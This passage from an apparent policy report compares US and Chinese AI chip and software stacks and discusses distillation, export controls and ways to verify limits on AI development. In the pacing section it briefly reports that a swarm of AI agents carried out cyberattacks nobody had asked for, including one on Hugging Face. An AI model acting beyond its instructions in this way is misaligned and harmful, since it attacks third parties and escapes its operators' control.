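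Shan and Patel looked at different evidence from Epoch. Epoch modelled chip production in detail but did not measure CANN's performance. It based its judgement of the software on the R2 failure and on Chinese labs' continued preference for Nvidia's chips when they can get them. That preference is weak evidence about software, since Nvidia's hardware is also much faster. Shan and Patel ran small tests on an Ascend 950PR, measuring, for example, how long its cores wait for data when many of them read memory at once. They also studied how V4.1 Flash runs and examined DeepSeek's new Ascend tools, which came out after Epoch's report.

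Their evidence is more direct, but it concerns an unusual user. DeepSeek has some of the best kernel programmers in the industry and had Huawei's full support. CANN can be good enough for DeepSeek and still be difficult for an ordinary company to use, which would fit the developer complaints that Bruegel found. The evidence is also much better for inference than for pre-training. A fair comparison would run the same models on both companies' chips under the same conditions. Shan and colleagues said in June that they planned to publish one for inference.

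Even Epoch AI thinks CANN could catch up. Nvidia's software improved partly because leading labs kept finding its weak points, and Chinese labs could now do the same for Huawei. Since they often publish their work, they may also tell Huawei more about their models than American labs would tell a supplier. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two people who say DeepSeek is already helping to shape the design of future Ascend chips.

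### Whether the same code runs on both chips

If shared tools let developers write code once and run it on either country's chips, the two stacks would not count as split under the compatibility test. Whether developers can do this depends on what they want to move.

| What moves | Does it run on both? | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | Sometimes a change of number format |
| Model code in PyTorch | Mostly | An add-on for Ascend, plus a kernel for every operation |
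| Kernels in TileLang | Often not without changes | New code for memory and timing |
| Kernels in CUDA or Huawei's Ascend C | No | A rewrite |

PyTorch hides the differences between chips from most programmers. AscendNPU IR's developer guide *TileLang接入* shows how to load Huawei's add-on, torch_npu, and then use PyTorch on an Ascend chip. This works well as long as good Ascend kernels already exist for every operation in the model.

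TileLang is well known on both sides and gives programmers one language for Nvidia and Ascend chips, but its help is limited because the kernels still differ. In late 2025, tile-ai's *TileLang-Ascend*, the documentation for the language's Ascend version, showed that programmers had to specify memory areas specific to Ascend and which core ran each part of the code. The compiler could already insert some of the signals between cores automatically, so TileLang may become more portable. But DeepSeek's September release still consisted of a separate Ascend counterpart to each of its Nvidia tools.

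The two sides stay compatible because labs such as DeepSeek write and maintain two sets of kernels. DeepInfer supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips as well as Ascend. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with inference on Ascend in mind, yet the model also ran on Nvidia's chips at release. DeepSeek has a good reason to keep supporting both, because most of its potential users abroad have Nvidia chips. A Chinese lab that cared only about customers at home would have less reason to do so.

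### Chinese models abroad

Because DeepSeek published V4's weights, an American company can run the model on Nvidia chips in an American data centre without sending money or data to China. García-Herrero's forecast for models relies on downloaded copies like these, which no lab can take back. But a lab can keep the weights of its next model private, and users who depend on free Chinese models would then fall behind.

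The most widely repeated figure on the spread of Chinese models, that 80 percent of American startups use them, misstates a guess by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Economist quoted him in August 2025 on startups that pitched to the firm and built on open models, and he guessed that there was an 80 percent chance that such a company was using a Chinese one. He later explained that only 20 to 30 percent of startups used open models at all, so the share using Chinese models would be 16 to 24 percent. That estimate is one investor's impression of companies seeking investment, and it is more than a year old.

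Records of actual use are better evidence. Developers use OpenRouter to send requests to models from many labs. *State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open-weight models handled about 1 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, with an average of about 13 percent. By mid-2026, OpenRouter was sending about 1.1 trillion tokens a day to DeepSeek's three leading models alone, according to Cunningham. These figures are worldwide, so they don't show how many American companies use Chinese models. They probably also overstate Chinese models' share of the whole market, because developers who use OpenRouter are the ones most likely to shop around for a cheap model, and large companies often buy directly from American labs.

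Some of this trade does not depend on published weights. ByteDance sells access to its video model Seedance, and overseas customers provide half the revenue, according to TechNode. A government could block such a service much more easily than it could stop people from using weights they have already downloaded.

### Closed American models and distillation

Far less moves openly in the other direction, from the United States to China. OpenAI has blocked access to its API from China since July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its services, wherever they are based. American companies selling in China therefore often need a Chinese model. TechNode reported in November 2026 that Apple had been testing its AI features there with Alibaba's Qwen.

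In practice, some users get past the barrier. The same month, TechNode reported that ByteDance had tightened limits on its employees' access to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, even for those who paid for it themselves. The company would have had little reason to do this if its employees couldn't use these tools.

Through distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, such leaks can move capability between countries without the stronger model's weights or the chips that trained it crossing a border. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

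If Anthropic is right, distillation leaves traces, at least in the records of the company whose model is being copied. Distillation is much harder to prove from the finished model. In late 2026 American companies and the US government both acted against it. Closing accounts and checking customers' identities can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a determined lab can open new accounts or buy answers through an intermediary. Keeping a model unreleased would work better, but the company could not sell it.

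The effect of these measures on Chinese models is still unclear. A lab that loses access to Claude keeps the answers it has already collected, so any slowdown would appear only in later models, and it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of having fewer chips. It is also unclear how much Chinese labs depend on distillation, since they do original work too, such as V4's attention mechanism.

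Distillation matters most in post-training, which can improve a model greatly. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4-Flash without changing its size or architecture. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek said that more post-training alone had put the model well ahead of the preview version of the larger V4-Pro on several tests of coding and agent work. There is no evidence that this update used an American model's answers. But if post-training can improve a model that much, losing a good source of answers could set a lab back considerably, unless its own models have become strong enough to supply them.

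## What a split would mean for governing AI

### How using leverage can weaken it

A government that controls a supply can use it to restrain another country's AI development only while that country needs it, and each restriction gives that country a reason to find a substitute. Huawei is the usual example. According to Brookings, the company developed its own chips after Washington cut it off from American ones, and in September 2023 it announced a phone with a 7-nanometre processor that SMIC had made in China. A commentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) argues that US restrictions have likewise sped up the growth of competing AI ecosystems.

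Huawei's phone shows that controls can motivate a buyer, but China no longer lacks the motivation to make its own AI chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, rejects the idea that selling China better Nvidia chips would slow its self-reliance, partly because Chinese companies can't make enough chips to meet demand anyway. Refusing to sell chips sends customers to Huawei, but Washington can limit what Huawei makes for them by withholding chipmaking tools. If the aim were only to preserve leverage, the US might do best to sell chips and withhold tools, provided Beijing let the chips in.

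China could also weaken its own leverage by using it. Its licensing of rare earths and other critical minerals has turned export controls into what the Asia Society calls a "two-way leverage contest". But if Beijing withheld magnets for long, American companies would have a much stronger reason to pay for mines and factories elsewhere.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

In December 2026 Rhodium Group estimated how the balance of computing power would change under two US policies. In one, the United States bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud providers. In the other, it enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Each ratio below is the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese companies, wherever they get it.

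| US policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip production | Lead in 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

At each level of Chinese production considered here, strict enforcement gives the US a larger lead than bargaining does, so enforcement is clearly better for that lead if American policy doesn't affect Chinese production. But controls may speed up Chinese production. If production would be weak under bargaining and strong under enforcement, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and enforcement would have given the US only a few years of greater advantage. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, with Beijing pursuing self-reliance throughout. That makes it less likely that Chinese production depends so heavily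 on US policy, though controls could still affect how quickly China succeeds.

The ratios also leave out one advantage of bargaining. An American cloud company can see who rents its chips and can cut a customer off, whereas a chip sold to a Chinese company keeps working whatever Washington later decides. Renting therefore preserves both of the powers that Farrell and Newman describe.

These ratios are much smaller than Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia's output in 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's, but they measure different things. Epoch compares what the two companies make in one year. Rhodium compares the stocks of chips that China and the US have built up over several years. It counts American chips in China's stock and excludes the many chips Nvidia sells to other countries from the American stock.

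### The dispute over pacing

The value of a temporary lead depends on how AI develops in the next few years. In September 2026 Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two of work on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger.

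The plan would place outside evaluators inside each leading company, have companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seek coordination with authoritarian governments. China matters because its labs could catch up while American ones held back. Rhodium Group summarises the resulting argument as saying that the US can slow its own development only if China slows too, so it should make its export controls as tight as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called for working with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Anthropic has taken some steps alone, so it doesn't make every measure conditional on Chinese restraint.

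Jensen Huang and others who oppose tighter controls see recursive self-improvement as another step in normal AI development. On that view, there is no brief window in which a lead becomes decisive, so the worry that controls hasten Chinese self-reliance matters more.

Both camps have money at stake, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself, even though Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had also responded favourably to the proposal.

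The two camps disagree partly about which years in Rhodium's table matter most. If the leader in AI could gain a decisive advantage within months, 2027 matters most, and enforcement looks valuable. If the effects of self-improvement build up gradually, 2030 and later years matter more, and by then Chinese production could cancel much of the gain from enforcement.

Export controls can slow China without its consent, but a shared limit needs Beijing's agreement. This is a difficulty for Amodei's position, because he wants to keep the controls, and relaxing them is the most obvious thing Washington could offer in return.

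### How counting chips could verify a limit

Neither government is likely to accept a limit on AI unless it can check that the other is complying. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress recommends using the existing US-China dialogue on AI to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

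Most proposals focus on training. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. Barnett describes a system in which governments would ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory to make sure they arrive there.

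This system builds on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the agreement's limit on training runs with those in other proposals. The agreement would ban runs above 10^24 operations, while the most permissive proposals set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

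Inspectors would have to monitor the chips they know about, track new ones and find any that a country has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips would be the hardest part. They cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

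Satellites can help find large data centres. A data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment resembles what a hospital or supermarket might have, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

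### Chips from a supply chain the other side cannot inspect

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. Barnett calls this concentration a "governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment. A draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* comes with notes on what inspectors should watch, including high-bandwidth memory, processor production, packaging and ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

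That plan fits Nvidia's supply chain much better than Huawei's. SMIC makes Huawei's processors without extreme ultraviolet machines, so inspectors could not learn about its output by tracking those machines. The treaty's notes suggest that inspectors could recognise AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, but about half of the Ascend chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 have none. To check for other features, such as units specialised for matrix arithmetic, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

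With that access, the task might be manageable, because China's supply chain also runs through a few large companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors, cameras and interviews with employees could check a factory's true capacity and reveal unauthorised production. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can yet build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because such factories are too large and complex. China's known factories are therefore the main concern.

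If Beijing refused access, American officials would have to estimate Chinese production from outside, much as Epoch does, and small errors would matter. If Huawei made 10 percent more computing power in 2026 than outsiders believed, the excess would equal about 88,000 H100s, which is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could hide. Running at a third of its peak speed, a cluster of that size would pass the 10^24 limit in about ten hours but would need more than a year to reach 10^27. Enforcing a strict limit would therefore require much better access to Chinese factories than enforcing a loose one.

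Existing plans for checking exported chips wouldn't cover chips made and used in China, which have no exporter. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks that private companies could carry out with BIS, but acknowledges that most of them rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chip's owner.

Separate supply chains would also weaken the incentive to join an AI agreement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* treats the right to make and own chips as a reward for joining the treaty it proposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would deny the most advanced chips to countries that stay out. Losing access would put little pressure on China if it made its own, and if Huawei ever had enough chips to export, other countries could stay out too.

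Checking what known chips are doing is more promising. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to do it. Security features inside the chips could give the most precise evidence, but each government would have to trust chips designed by the other's companies. Two kinds of external device would partly avoid this problem, and engineers could fit them to existing chips. One would intercept the data that passes between chips, and the other would measure how much power the chips use. The other three methods rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

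*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that monitors the connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes short fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves and sends only the fingerprints to inspectors, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick records at random and have a secure facility check that they match the declared work. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching it. Neither government has to trust a processor supplied by the other, so the design could suit a divided supply chain, but it can't find undeclared data centres.

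These methods are still immature. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical ones until research improves them. In an August 2026 blog post, the verification hardware company Amodo described its own pilot on Nvidia H200s and another by the startup Lucid Computing on H100s. Re-running a model's work exactly is already difficult, so an agreement that covered Ascend chips would need similar tests on them. Koopmanschap and Barten did not model how the US and China would check each other's enforcement.

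### Whether independent powers would bargain more easily

A split might nevertheless make an agreement easier to reach. While China depends on foreign chips and tools, it has a reason to become self-sufficient before accepting any limits, and Washington can hope that export controls will make an agreement unnecessary. If neither country depended on the other's technology, neither would gain much by delaying an agreement.

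Arms control offers some support for this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union had separate nuclear industries. Barnett points out that they still accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. Barnett also thinks a deal between the US and China could anchor a wider agreement, with each bringing in its allies, and that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries. This is a reason to prefer two blocs to many, but Barnett doesn't argue that separate supply chains would help.

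One weakness in the comparison is that the superpowers had roughly comparable arsenals when they negotiated START, while Rhodium expects the US to have several times China's computing power through 2030. Beijing may refuse an agreement that locks in its disadvantage, and Washington may see little need to limit itself while it is so far ahead.

Some cooperation has begun without a full split. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September 2026 towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A month earlier, Rhodium Group judged that fear of models capable of large cyberattacks was pushing both governments towards a common approach to releasing such models. Reporting an incident requires much less trust than opening a chip factory, so the steps towards a hotline set a modest precedent.

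### Pressure on other countries

Barnett's idea of a bilateral deal assumes that the two powers can bring other countries with them. Both are trying to recruit partners. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. In July 2026 China brought 29 countries together in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it presents as a body for the Global South. García-Herrero writes in Caixin Global that neither is yet a settled bloc, but that Washington has reportedly warned countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement that they can't belong to both.

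Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica. According to García-Herrero, the Trump administration assured it in May 2026 that joining did not mean choosing between the United States and China, but by August had sent it a letter telling it to choose. Despite its membership, Singapore was still subject to the extra licence requirement in the November rule. On 23 November the US Commerce Department also blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials had been investigating over the supply of American computing power to Chinese customers.

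García-Herrero thinks a ban on Chinese models would badly damage Singapore's economy and be impossible to enforce. The European Union is in a similar position. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June 2026, the same month as a package of technology measures meant to help it avoid choosing a side.

American pressure may push some countries towards Chinese technology. According to Rhodium Group, the sudden suspension of an Anthropic model in the summer of 2026 angered governments and companies that saw dependence on closed American models as a threat to their sovereignty, and it made open-weight models more attractive. Rhodium argues that the US needs its partners, since no Western country alone can match the size of China's market and production. That gives the partners some power to resist a US ultimatum.

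### China's draft controls on AI technology

Countries that adopt Chinese models would still depend on Beijing for future ones. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

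The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect models people abroad have already downloaded. Other open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. If that process covered new open-weight models, Beijing could stop a lab from publishing one. That would give China an official way to control the spread of models just as the US has repealed its own export category for model weights. An agreement on dangerous models could rely on these controls, but Beijing could also use them to decide which countries receive China's best models.
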